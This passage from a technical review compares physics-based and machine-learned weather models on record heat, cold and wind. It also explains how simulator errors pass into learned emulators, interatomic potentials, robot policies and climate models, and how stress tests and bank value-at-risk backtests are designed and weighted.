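|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 65 | 49 | 46 | 62 | 62 |
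| GraphCast | 70 | 50 | 70 | 37 | 91 | 68 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 50 | 94 | 43 | 96 | 76 |
| Aurora | 73 | 29 | 65 | 22 | 90 | 36 |

HRES forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred, but 1.5 times as many heat records. The learned models forecast too few records of every kind, and Aurora forecast only about 15 wind records for every 100 that occurred. False alarms made up 65% to 86% of HRES's threshold-weighted squared error, so a score that excludes them omits most of that error.

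Splitting that score into its parts showed that all four models had similar discrimination, although Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. The assumption of equal information in the example above is therefore roughly right for these models. Most of the difference between their scores came from miscalibration, where HRES tends to do badly because it isn't designed to predict the mean. Neither its poor result here nor its good result on observed records is a general measure of its quality.

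The counts in the table may matter more than any of the scores to someone who issues warnings directly from a single forecast. That person would have missed at least 90% of wind records with a learned model and 62% with HRES, and 62% of the wind-record warnings based on HRES would have been false.

The results also depend on the area covered. When oceans and Antarctica were included, HRES forecast only about a third as many heat records as occurred, instead of too many. Over this larger area, Aurora had smaller errors than HRES on heat records at every lead time, even when the researchers scored only cases in which a record occurred.

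### Ensembles on heat records

Comparing ensembles avoids having to decide what a single forecast value represents. Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022, at lead times of up to five days. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The learned ensembles scored better at every threshold and lead time, and on every proper score, in the main comparison.

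Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

Like the errors on observed records, this measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so an ensemble can lower its miss rate by spreading its members more widely. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members to the physics-based ensemble's 50, which gave it a few more chances to reach the outcome.

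Wessel and colleagues included a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It missed only 9–16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast records too often. Records occurred 0.72 times as often as it forecast, compared with 0.97 times for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 times for the raw physics-based ensemble. On the Brier score, which counts false alarms as well as misses, the corrected ensemble was 14% better than the raw one. This simple correction provided more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement, so comparisons with the raw ensemble overstate what a weather service would gain by switching.

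The improvement also varied by region. Over Asia, WeatherNext 2's Brier scores for heat extremes were 31–32% better than those of the raw physics-based ensemble. In Australia and the southern extratropics, WeatherGen's advantage on records was only 1–2%. The heatwaves that happened to occur in 2022 strongly affect these figures.

### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the learned ensembles keep their advantage as outcomes move further past the record. They measured the distance past the record in units of local variability, defined as the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's most extreme value. They raised the threshold in steps from the record itself to two units beyond it.

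The study covers heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days, and uses ERA5 as the ground truth. It compares the physics-based ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and three other learned ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen.

For heat, the learned ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew with the margin above the record. In forecasts two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better at the record and 55–62% better two units above it. At ten days, it was 2–10% better at the record and 26–46% better two units above it.

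For cold records, the learned ensembles were generally better than the physics-based ensemble, but in two-day forecasts the advantage of three of the four shrank as the margin by which the record was broken grew. The learned ensembles did less well on wind records. ArchesWeatherGen was better than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold and lead time. U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also better in two-day forecasts, but in ten-day forecasts they were about 5% worse at the most extreme threshold. GenCast-mini was worse throughout.

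The growing advantage on heat is weaker evidence than it appears. Only 28 cases, each a single grid cell at one time, passed the most extreme heat threshold, and some may have belonged to the same heatwave. On those cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS for forecasts two days ahead was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. WeatherNext 2's better overall score came from the millions of other cases, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred.

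Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast the worst heat when it comes. The cold records are better evidence of how models forecast extremes that do occur. On the 203 cases beyond the most extreme cold threshold, WeatherNext 2's average penalty two days ahead was 0.38 degrees, against 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble. All four learned ensembles did better than the physics-based one in these cases.

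### Which data count as the truth

These two ensemble studies seem to disagree about the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast heat records too rarely in 2022, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast the most extreme ones far too often. The studies use different thresholds and grids, and they check the forecasts against different data. Wessel and colleagues base their main results on ECMWF's operational analyses, while Van Velthoven and colleagues base theirs on ERA5.

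ERA5 and the operational analyses often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues count 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analyses, but only 317,268 appear in both. These totals are higher than Zhang and colleagues' partly because Wessel and colleagues keep a separate record for each hour of the day, so hot nights also count. The operational analyses, which have a finer grid and use a newer version of the weather model, contain many more records over mountains and along coasts.

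Learned models reproduce the biases of their training data, so the data used to score forecasts can decide which model comes out ahead. When Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts against ERA5 instead of the operational analyses, most of the learned ensembles' advantage disappeared. The physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC, three days ahead, but the learned ensembles were still better for records at noon, three and a half days ahead. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in forecasts for 2020. It scored clearly better than the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but came last against the operational analyses.

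Weather stations provide a more independent check, although both datasets draw on station readings. Across 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. For WeatherGen the figures were 7% and 16%. These advantages are smaller than when the forecasts are scored against the operational analyses, but they favour the same models. Even so, 50–52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Results from gridded data therefore understate how often a particular place would have a record that no member had forecast.

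Van Velthoven and colleagues also returned to the deterministic forecasts for 2020. They used the same record-breaking events from ERA5 throughout and changed only the data against which they measured the errors. The table gives root mean squared errors for forecasts two days ahead, in degrees for heat and cold and in metres per second for wind.

| Records | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
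|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | Operational analyses | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold | Operational analyses | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | Operational analyses | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For temperature, each kind of model has smaller errors than the other when forecasts are scored against the data it starts from. HRES has the largest errors on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, and the smallest when scored against the operational analyses. The ranking also reverses across all temperature cases, so the reversal isn't specific to extremes.

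In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual convention of judging each model against its own reference data. This is meant to be fair to both models, but it means that the errors on heat records in the table, 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast, are measured against different targets. Zhang and colleagues found that on the heat and cold records in ERA5, the operational analyses used to judge HRES were slightly less extreme than ERA5, which would make HRES's target a little easier.

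The dataset treated as truth also affects the result of the check that selects cases by forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues found 1,716 cases in which HRES and GraphCast both forecast a heat record. GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 degrees, compared with 1.31 for HRES), but HRES had the smaller error against the operational analyses (0.90 degrees, compared with 1.09 for GraphCast). This does not fully invalidate Zhang and colleagues' check, because they used the version of GraphCast fine-tuned on the operational analyses. Those analyses are a more suitable truth for that version than for the one trained only on ERA5.

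HRES's advantage on wind records is more robust. Its errors on observed wind records were smaller than every learned model's two, five and ten days ahead, against both ERA5 and the operational analyses. Smoothing of sharp wind peaks might explain much of this advantage. When HRES and a learned model both forecast a wind record, the learned model had the smaller error against ERA5, and the results against the operational analyses were mixed.

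### What is settled and what remains untested

None of the later studies disputes that deterministic learned models forecast too few records over land, or overturns the finding that HRES has smaller errors on observed wind records. They do refute the argument that because the shortfall grows, the models must be structurally unable to extrapolate. The claim that physics-based models are generally better on record heat also fails, because learned ensembles beat the physics-based ensemble in 2022, whether the forecasts were scored against the operational analyses or weather stations.

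The evidence for the learned ensembles is recent and narrow. Zhang and colleagues' study was published in *Science Advances*, but the four later studies are preprints, three of them from October 2026. The main ensemble results all come from 2022, and a year with different heatwaves and storms could change the size of the advantage and perhaps reverse it in some regions. ECMWF has also refined the grid of its physics-based ensemble since then, so the comparison may not hold for the current system.

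The archives can't isolate extrapolation either. A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data, and models trained up to different years have different extremes in their data. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the version of WeatherNext 2 in the 2022 archive trained on data up to 2021. Wessel and colleagues' baseline ends in 2017, so some of their records may be less extreme than values for the same place in WeatherNext 2's training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoid this by extending their baseline to 2021. But they score forecasts against ERA5, which may penalize the physics-based ensemble for having a slightly different climate, and they acknowledge that this could account for part of the growing advantage on heat.

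In a partial check that measured outcomes with the operational analyses instead of ERA5, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the heat record itself. They did better than the ensemble at more extreme thresholds, except for GenCast-mini five days ahead. Their relative improvement at more extreme thresholds therefore doesn't depend entirely on using ERA5 to measure the outcomes, although the thresholds still came from ERA5.

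Rainfall has had much less testing than temperature or wind. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases and depends heavily on resolution. The June study by Biegert and colleagues included 14,417 monthly records of 24-hour rainfall in 2020, which GraphCast forecast better than HRES, particularly at short lead times. But that study used ERA5 as the truth, recalibrated the forecasts first, and averaged rain over grid cells about 170 kilometres across at the equator. A cloudburst that floods one town could barely show up in such data. None of the five studies tested ensemble forecasts of record rainfall against rain gauges.

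## How errors in physical models pass into learned ones

In the studies of record-breaking weather, some rankings reversed depending on whether ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analyses served as the truth. Both datasets come partly from physical models, which have errors at extremes. A learned model can learn these errors in training, and a test against the same physical model won't reveal them.

### Why physical models fail at extremes

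The basic equations of a physical model usually hold at extremes. Newton's laws, for example, still apply in a hurricane. But a weather model's grid is too coarse to resolve sea spray or waves a few centimetres long, so developers represent their effects with simplified formulas called *parametrisations*. They fit these formulas mostly to measurements from ordinary conditions.

One such formula gives the drag between the wind and the sea. The force per unit area is

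τ = ρCU²

where ρ is the density of air, U the wind speed 10 metres above the surface and C the drag coefficient. In ordinary winds C rises with wind speed, because the sea gets rougher. Powell, in *Drag Coefficient Behavior in Tropical Cyclones*, notes that many models extrapolated C from field studies in winds below 25 metres per second.

Measurements from instruments that aircraft dropped into tropical cyclones contradicted the extrapolation. Powell, Vickery and Reinhold (2003), in *Reduced drag coefficient for high wind speeds in tropical cyclones*, found that the drag coefficient levelled off and possibly fell as winds grew stronger. Powell (2008), in *New findings on drag coefficient behavior in tropical cyclones*, used 1,270 wind profiles and found that the coefficient peaked at 0.002 in winds of 41 metres per second and was only 0.0006 at 61 metres per second.

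By these figures, the drag force falls by about a third between 41 and 61 metres per second. In a model that kept C at 0.002, the force would more than double over that range and end up 3.3 times too large. If the model's C kept rising, the error would be larger. Too much drag slows the wind, so the model's strongest storms come out too weak, even if it predicts ordinary winds very well.

ECMWF lists several possible reasons for the change, including sea spray and the separation of airflow from the waves. These two effects are absent in lighter winds, so more measurements there could not have revealed them.

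Until 2020, ECMWF's physical model used a constant value for a parameter that controls the roughness of the sea. Bidlot, Prates and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing tropical cyclone wind forecasts*, report that the model's maximum winds in tropical cyclones were generally too low. ECMWF then cut the parameter sharply for winds above 35 metres per second. In test forecasts started during Hurricane Irma in 2017, the change produced many more very high winds, up to about 70 metres per second. ECMWF's *IFS upgrade improves near surface wind and temperature forecasts* describes a further revision in the 2024 version of the model to address "a known underestimation of extreme ocean wind speeds". ECMWF built ERA5 with a 2016 version of the model, which has neither change.

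### Three routes into a learned system

An error in a physical model can affect a learned system in three ways. Developers may train the system on the physical model's output, as they do with ERA5. They may let a robot or control system learn by trial and error inside a simulator. Or they may treat a simulator's output as the right answer when they test the system, which hides any errors the system learned from that simulator in training.

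Suppose a storm's wind peaks at 50 metres per second. A simulator underestimates peak wind by 10% and gives 45. An emulator, a learned model trained to reproduce the simulator's output, underestimates the simulator's peaks by a further 5% and gives 42.75. Testing the emulator against the simulator shows a shortfall of 5%, but its shortfall against the real storm is 14.5%. The wind load on a structure is proportional to the square of wind speed, so the emulator underestimates the load by about 27% (0.855² ≈ 0.73). A building designed for the emulator's load would face a load 37% larger.

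Testing against the simulator can also lead to picking the wrong model. A second emulator that overstates the simulator's peaks by 5% gives 47.25, which is 5.5% below the true value of 50. It gets the same test score as the first emulator, although its true error is less than half as large. An emulator that gave exactly 50 would appear 11% too high and would rank last.

The error in how often extremes occur can be larger still. Suppose a wind of 50 metres per second has a 1% chance each year, and the chance falls tenfold for every further 10 metres per second. The emulator gives 50 only when the real wind reaches 58.5, which has about a 0.14% chance each year. Someone relying on the emulator would think a once-in-a-century wind comes about once in 700 years.

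### Cyclones in ERA5 and in the models trained on it

Meteorological agencies estimate the strength of every tropical cyclone from all the available observations and publish the results as *best-track* records. According to *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025), ERA5 does not fully capture the intensities in these records, though it represents central pressure somewhat better than wind. Part of the gap exists because ERA5 gives averages over grid cells, while best-track values are estimates at a point. Because of this gap, a model trained to reproduce ERA5 can't directly produce intensities that match the best-track records.

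*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) measured the resulting errors in forecasts of northern-hemisphere cyclones from May to November 2023. It tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet, all trained on ERA5, using more than 1,200 forecasts. All but the older FourCastNet predicted the storms' tracks about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model. But after three days, the learned models' maximum winds were about 40 knots (21 metres per second) too low. The average error was almost the same size as the bias, so nearly every forecast was too low.

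The learned models can have inherited only part of this bias from ERA5. ECMWF's physics-based forecasts started about 20 knots too low, but that bias stayed roughly constant. The learned models started from the analyses of a US physics-based model. Within 12 hours their bias was larger than ECMWF's, and it kept growing for about three days. As in the wind example, the learned models seem to have added their own error to the one in their training data.

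Training on squared error is a likely source of the additional error. If a forecast puts a compact storm slightly in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once for strong winds where there were none and once for missing the real ones. A weaker, broader storm gets a better score. To see how much this could matter, the researchers took an idealized storm with winds of 53 knots, moved it by 15 kilometres (a typical six-hour track error) and found the peak wind and radius that minimized the squared difference from the original. They repeated this 28 times to represent a week's forecast. The storm's final winds were about as weak as those in the learned models' forecasts, but it weakened more slowly than the forecast storms during the first day.

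Forecasters can correct part of the bias by comparing a recent forecast with the storm's current strength and shifting the rest of the forecast by the difference. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, this correction reduced the learned models' errors considerably, but the errors were still larger than those of a simple statistical baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour.

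Other errors may pass from physical to learned models in weakened form. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble is worse at forecasting heat extremes at night than by day, because the air near the ground is often stable at night and hard to simulate. Wessel and colleagues found a weaker day–night difference in learned ensembles, and suggest that it may come from the analyses used to train those models.

Testing a learned model against ERA5 would not fully reveal an error that the model shares with ERA5. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) raises this problem for forecasts of the conditions that favor tornadoes. Earlier studies suggest that ERA5 understates the highest values of wind shear (the change in wind with height) and of the energy available to thunderstorms. The paper used ERA5 both to start the learned models'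 forecasts and to judge them, and warns that this may make the models look more skilful than they would against independent observations.

### Materials away from equilibrium

Chemists and materials scientists use *interatomic potentials* to calculate the energy of a group of atoms from their positions. The slope of the energy gives the forces on the atoms. Learned potentials replace density-functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that is far slower. Most of their training data came from DFT calculations in which atoms settle into a stable arrangement, so the data contain few highly strained or energetic arrangements.

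In *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested three such potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on 1,000 compounds absent from their training data. They simulated each compound at 1,000 kelvin to reach high-energy states, then plotted the predicted forces against the DFT forces. The slope should be 1, but for each potential it was below 1 in more than 90% of compounds, so the simulated materials were systematically too soft.

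This matters for rare events such as an ion jumping from one site in a battery material to another. To jump, the ion needs enough extra energy, called the barrier, to pass through a high-energy state. On about 470 possible paths for magnesium ions, the potentials mostly underestimated the barrier, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts. The jump rate is roughly proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so a barrier that is 0.3 electronvolts too low makes the predicted jumps about 100,000 times too frequent.

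This softness came from the choice of which states to calculate, not from DFT itself, which gives larger forces for the same high-energy states. Correcting it can therefore take few new calculations. Deng and colleagues multiplied CHGNet's energy by a constant, which scales every force by the same factor, and fitted the constant to a single high-energy arrangement of one compound. On other arrangements of that compound, the slope rose from 0.859 to 0.965 and the average force error fell by 13%. Retraining the whole potential with ten arrangements reduced the error by 34%. These gains were measured on the compound that supplied the extra data, so they don't show that one calculation would correct the model for every material.

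The correction may also be harder when the soft potential generates the additional training data. Even if DFT supplies the correct forces for each arrangement, the potential has determined which arrangements appear in the data. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines this problem in liquids. It compares using the original potential throughout with retraining it at intervals, so that later arrangements come from an improved version.

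Learned potentials can also inherit errors from the DFT calculations they are trained on. In *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026) explain that most training data use settings that the Materials Project, a large public database, fixed more than a decade ago. For a number of rare-earth elements, these settings treat some electrons as inert, which gives many compounds the wrong magnetic properties. On a test that used the same settings, a learned potential that reproduced these results exactly would get a perfect score, while one trained on better calculations would score lower.

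De Breuck and colleagues therefore recalculated a standard test set with updated settings and added tests at pressures up to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. At 25 gigapascals, five published potentials had errors of 56 to 68 millielectronvolts per atom, but at 150 gigapascals their errors ranged from 381 to 4,976. Of the four potentials trained only on the newer dataset, TensorNet was the most accurate at ordinary pressure, but it was the least accurate of all five at 150 gigapascals. M3GNet went from second-worst of the five to best over the same pressure range.

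The models failed in different ways. TensorNet and another potential, QET, underestimated resistance to compression, so the simulated crystals collapsed and their volumes were off by 31% and 25%. A version of MACE got the volume right to within 4% but assigned the wrong energy to the crystal. That version had also trained on OMat24, which *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026) describes as about 118 million structures chosen to include states away from equilibrium. Training on those structures evidently did not prepare it for extreme compression.

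### Robots trained in simulation

A robot may need millions of attempts to learn a task by trial and error, so developers often use a simulator to train its control policy, the program that chooses its movements. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

Suppose that 1,000 candidate policies would perform equally well on a real robot, and that each one's simulated score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. If the developers choose the policy with the highest simulated score, that score will on average be about 3.2 points too high. Searching through more policies increases this average error. Testing the chosen policy again in the same simulator doesn't help, because the new score will contain the same error.

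A policy trained in a simulator can also fail in rare conditions that the simulator leaves out. A wheeled robot moving at speed v needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration. At 2 metres per second, that is about half a metre if μ is 0.4 and 2 metres if μ is 0.1. If friction in the simulator never falls below 0.4, a policy that always leaves one metre to stop will always stop in time in simulation, but it will hit the obstacle on a wet patch where μ is 0.1.

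Developers try to prevent such failures with *domain randomisation*, which varies friction, mass, sensor delays and other properties of the simulator during training. In this example it would work if the friction range extended down to 0.1. But a developer who doesn't know how slippery the floor can get may choose too narrow a range, and varying the existing properties can't add a mechanism the simulator lacks. If the developer tests the policy over the same range, only trials on a real robot will reveal the problem.

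### Climates warmer than the training data

Climate researchers want to use emulators for conditions that nobody has observed, so every projection of a much warmer world takes the emulator outside its training data. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups, all trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2014. The models took historical sea surface temperatures as input and simulated the atmosphere.

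Most of the learned models reproduced ERA5's average climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model, did. The comparison favoured them because they had trained on ERA5. Some understated the warming trend, even during the training period.

The groups then raised sea surface temperatures everywhere by 2 and 4 degrees. In physics-based models, the air over the sea warms by about as much as the water, and the land warms more. Three of the learned models, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, warmed the air over the sea too little and implausibly cooled the land. Two others warmed the land, but without the expected extra warming. Matching the historical climate well therefore did not guarantee that a model would get even the direction of change over land right.

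No observations exist for such a world, so a physics-based model, here GFDL-CM4, has to serve as the test standard. The cooling over land is still clearly an error, because it contradicts well-understood physics. Smaller differences between a learned model and GFDL-CM4 are harder to interpret, since either model could be wrong.

The models may have failed partly because they didn't receive carbon dioxide as an input. The protocol excluded it because a model can use its steady rise as a clock and memorize when particular events occurred. A similar version of ACE2 that received carbon dioxide had captured the historical warming trend. Carbon dioxide and temperature rise together in the historical record, so that success doesn't show that the model had learned how carbon dioxide affects temperature.

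### Whether built-in physics helps

Hybrid models keep some physical equations and learn the rest. In the comparison by Henn and colleagues, one version of NeuralGCM, a hybrid from Google, and DLESyM, which is fully learned, both came fairly close to GFDL-CM4's response to warmer seas. A model therefore did not have to be a hybrid to behave well outside its training climate. DLESyM's inputs may have helped, because its developers fill in values over land from the surrounding sea temperatures and raised those values too. But Henn and colleagues found that the treatment of land inputs did not by itself explain the differences between models.

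Another approach is to make a learned model obey conservation laws. *CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) describes an emulator of a US climate model that conserves dry air, moisture and total energy exactly. With seas warmer than in its training data, the emulator was still systematically too cold at high latitudes, especially in the northern winter. This is probably because it has no land or sea ice that can respond to the warming. Conserving energy globally does not ensure that a model distributes heat correctly.

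Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, tested physical structure more directly. They used seasons as a stand-in for climate change, training emulators on one season and testing them on the others. Some seasons are harder to predict, so they divided each model's error by the error of a model with the same design trained on the season being tested. Across 336 trained models and 1,008 tests, this ratio tended to be larger when the training and test seasons differed more.

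For a narrower task, predicting the sunlight and infrared radiation that reach the ground, the researchers trained three kinds of model on June to August:

- a physical model with separate formulas for clear and cloudy skies and only 38 adjustable parameters;
- standard neural networks;
- a network built from separate parts for clear and cloudy skies, each with access only to the variables relevant to it.

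The physical model lost the least accuracy when the season changed, but it was by far the least accurate in the season it was trained on, June to August. The standard networks were accurate in those months but much less accurate in other seasons. The divided network lost less accuracy than the standard networks when the season changed, and it was far more accurate than the physical model in the training season. Physical structure did help here, though it modestly reduced accuracy in familiar conditions.

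This result concerns average errors in unfamiliar seasons, so it is only indirect evidence about extremes. A change of season is also an imperfect stand-in for climate change. In a separate rainfall task, the researchers tested 200 networks to see whether those that performed best after a change of season also performed best after four decades of climate change, and found a statistically significant relationship in three of four regions.

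In the earlier river-flow experiments too, a hybrid model helped slightly on the largest floods, but forcing a network to conserve water did not. Conservation limits the total amount of water or energy, but the response to an extreme usually depends on how quickly the water or energy moves and where it goes.

### Whether simulated extremes help

A physical model can also generate extremes that the historical record lacks. This seems to work well for learned potentials. De Breuck and colleagues trained two versions of their potential, Tuga-FF, one on bulk materials at ordinary pressure and the other on a wider set that included compressed materials. At 150 gigapascals, the second version had an error of 21 millielectronvolts per atom, compared with 381 for the best of the five published potentials. The wider training did not measurably reduce accuracy at ordinary pressure, where both versions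 had an error of 13.6 millielectronvolts.

The comparison with the published potentials overstates the benefit of high-pressure data alone, because Tuga-FF also has a different design and was trained on many more calculations with the updated settings. Its developers also built the benchmark. But the compounds in the pressure test were not in its training data, so what it learned about compression did generalize to new materials.

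Simulated climates can help in the same way. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes ACE2-SOM, an emulator trained on simulations with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It reproduced an unseen simulation with tripled carbon dioxide, including how often extreme rain occurred and how that changed with warming. It was more accurate than a coarser version of the physical model it emulates. This was interpolation, because the tripled level lies between two training levels. If developers can simulate a more extreme climate than they expect to need, they can train on it so that the model has to interpolate rather than extrapolate, which is easier.

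In both tests, the reference answers came from the same kind of simulation as the training data. The results show that the learned models can reproduce DFT results at high pressure and a climate model's extreme rain, but not how closely those simulations match real compressed crystals or real storms.

Finer simulations can reduce the inherited error. *3DTCR* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs the inner structure of tropical cyclones to correct the intensities in a learned model's forecasts. The network is trained on storms simulated by WRF, a regional physics-based model that can run on a much finer grid than ERA5's. But ERA5 supplies the initial state and the conditions at the edges of each simulation, so errors in the storm's surroundings can still get in. WRF's own formula for drag at the sea surface may also introduce errors.

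The alternative is to correct the output against observations. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026), which proposes an AI system for insurers' catastrophe models, acknowledges that smoothing in ERA5 may make its generated storms too weak. It proposes to correct this by calibration, using extreme value theory and historical records of extremes. In the wind example, multiplying the emulator's peaks by 1.17 would remove the shortfall if it were 14.5% at every wind speed. But an error in the drag formula grows with the wind, so a factor fitted to storms with winds of 40 metres per second could be too small for a storm with winds of 60.

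## How stress tests are designed and weighted

A *stress test* examines a system under adverse conditions that the designer chooses, however often they occur in ordinary use. The test can therefore include as many extreme cases as the budget allows, without ordinary cases diluting their effect on the result. But the result depends on which conditions the designer chooses and how much weight each one gets.

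### Choosing scenarios

The simplest method is to replay past disasters. A bank can calculate what it would lose today if the market falls of October 1987 happened again, and an electricity company can run its demand model on data from Winter Storm Uri. Nobody can dismiss such a scenario as impossible. But there are few disasters to replay, and the next one may not resemble them. A learned model may also have been trained on data from the event. Zhao and colleagues point out that outsiders can't fully audit the data behind large pretrained time-series models, so a good result on a famous crisis may reflect recall rather than skill.

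A designer can raise the severity of a disturbance in steps, such as 5, 10 and 15 degrees of extra cold, and record the error at each step. The results show where a model starts to fail and whether it does so gradually or suddenly. However, changing only one variable misses failures that need a combination of conditions, and ten variables with five levels each give nearly ten million combinations.

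An algorithm can search those combinations for the worst plausible case, but someone has to decide what counts as plausible. A common choice for normally distributed risk factors is the region around the mean that contains 99% of outcomes. If the loss is a weighted sum of the factors, the worst loss in that region is k standard deviations above the mean loss, where k is the region's radius. The radius is 3.0 for two factors and 4.8 for ten, so adding eight factors that have no effect on the loss would put the "worst plausible" loss about 60% further above the mean. Searching separately for each model also produces different worst cases, so the models aren't tested on the same scenario.

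*Reverse stress testing* starts from a failure and works back to its most plausible cause. Gupta and Deo (2026) define this cause in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* as the point with the highest probability density among all points that produce the failure. Suppose a firm fails if two independent shocks add up to 10 or more. If each shock follows a standard normal distribution, the most likely cause is two shocks of 5. If each follows a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, it is one shock of about 9.6 and another of about 0.4. A firm that wrongly assumed normal shocks would prepare for two moderate shocks at once and overlook the single large one.

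Working backwards can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to test. But the most likely cause may be only slightly more likely than several others, and the search can't find a cause that is missing from the firm's model of its risks.

### Combining the results

The tester then has to combine the results. The table gives an invented example, in which an electricity company chooses between two demand models. Losses are in millions of dollars a day.

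| Scenario | Share of days | Loss with model A | Loss with model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Public holiday | 6% | 0 | 1 |
| Cold snap | 3% | 10 | 1 |
| Cold snap with failed sensors | 0.9% | 20 | 30 |
| Record cold with failing power plants | 0.1% | 100 | 50 |

Four reasonable ways of weighting these results give alternating answers:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
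|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any loss | 4% | 10% | A |
| Average loss per day | 0.58 | 0.41 | B |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of days | 28 | 32 | A |
| Loss in the worst scenario | 100 | 50 | B |

Scoring a model by its chance of any loss weights scenarios by probability alone, so a loss of 1 counts as much as a loss of 100. The average loss also accounts for the size of each loss, which suits a company that can absorb any single bad day. A company that a few bad days could ruin might prefer the expected shortfall, which here is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. For model A, that 1% is made up of the 0.9% of days with a loss of 20 and the 0.1% with a loss of 100, so the expected shortfall is (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100)/1, or 28.

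The expected shortfall depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate. If record cold with failing power plants occurred on 0.2% of days instead of 0.1%, the expected shortfall would be 36 for A and 34 for B, so B would rank higher. The ranking also depends on the percentage of days chosen, because B has the lower average loss over the worst 4% of days.

Judging models by their worst scenario doesn't require estimating how likely each scenario is, but a model could then improve in every other scenario without improving its score. When the scenarios are groups of test cases, chance also affects which group looks worst. If a model's true failure rate is 10% in each of 20 groups, and the tester samples 100 cases per group, the worst group will typically show a failure rate of about 16%.

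Giving every scenario equal weight also avoids the need for probabilities. In the example, B does better under equal weights, with an average loss of 16.4 compared with 26 for A. But the result depends on how finely the designer divided the scenarios. Splitting the failed-sensor scenario into six, one for each type of sensor, would put A slightly ahead, even if the losses in all six were the same as before.

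### What banks learned

Banks have the longest record of testing models against extreme losses. Their standard measure was *value-at-risk*, which at the 99% level is the loss a bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Supervisors backtested these models by counting how often actual losses exceeded the value-at-risk.

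If a 99% value-at-risk model is accurate, losses should exceed its stated value on an average of 2.5 days in 250 trading days, about a year. The Basel rules put a model with up to four of these exceedances in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red zone, with higher capital requirements outside the green zone. If exceedances are independent, an accurate model has an 11% chance of falling outside the green zone, and a model with twice the expected rate of exceedances has a 44% chance of staying in it.

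The backtest also does not measure the size of the exceedances. A bank with a value-at-risk of $10 million gets the same result from three losses of $11 million as from three losses of $100 million.

Value-at-risk, which banks use to measure risk, has the same blind spot. A loan with a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million has a 99% value-at-risk of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 1%. Splitting the money between two independent loans with the same default risk raises the chance of some loss to about 1.8%, so value-at-risk rises to $50 million even though the bank has spread its risk. Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes, falls from $90 million to about $50 million.

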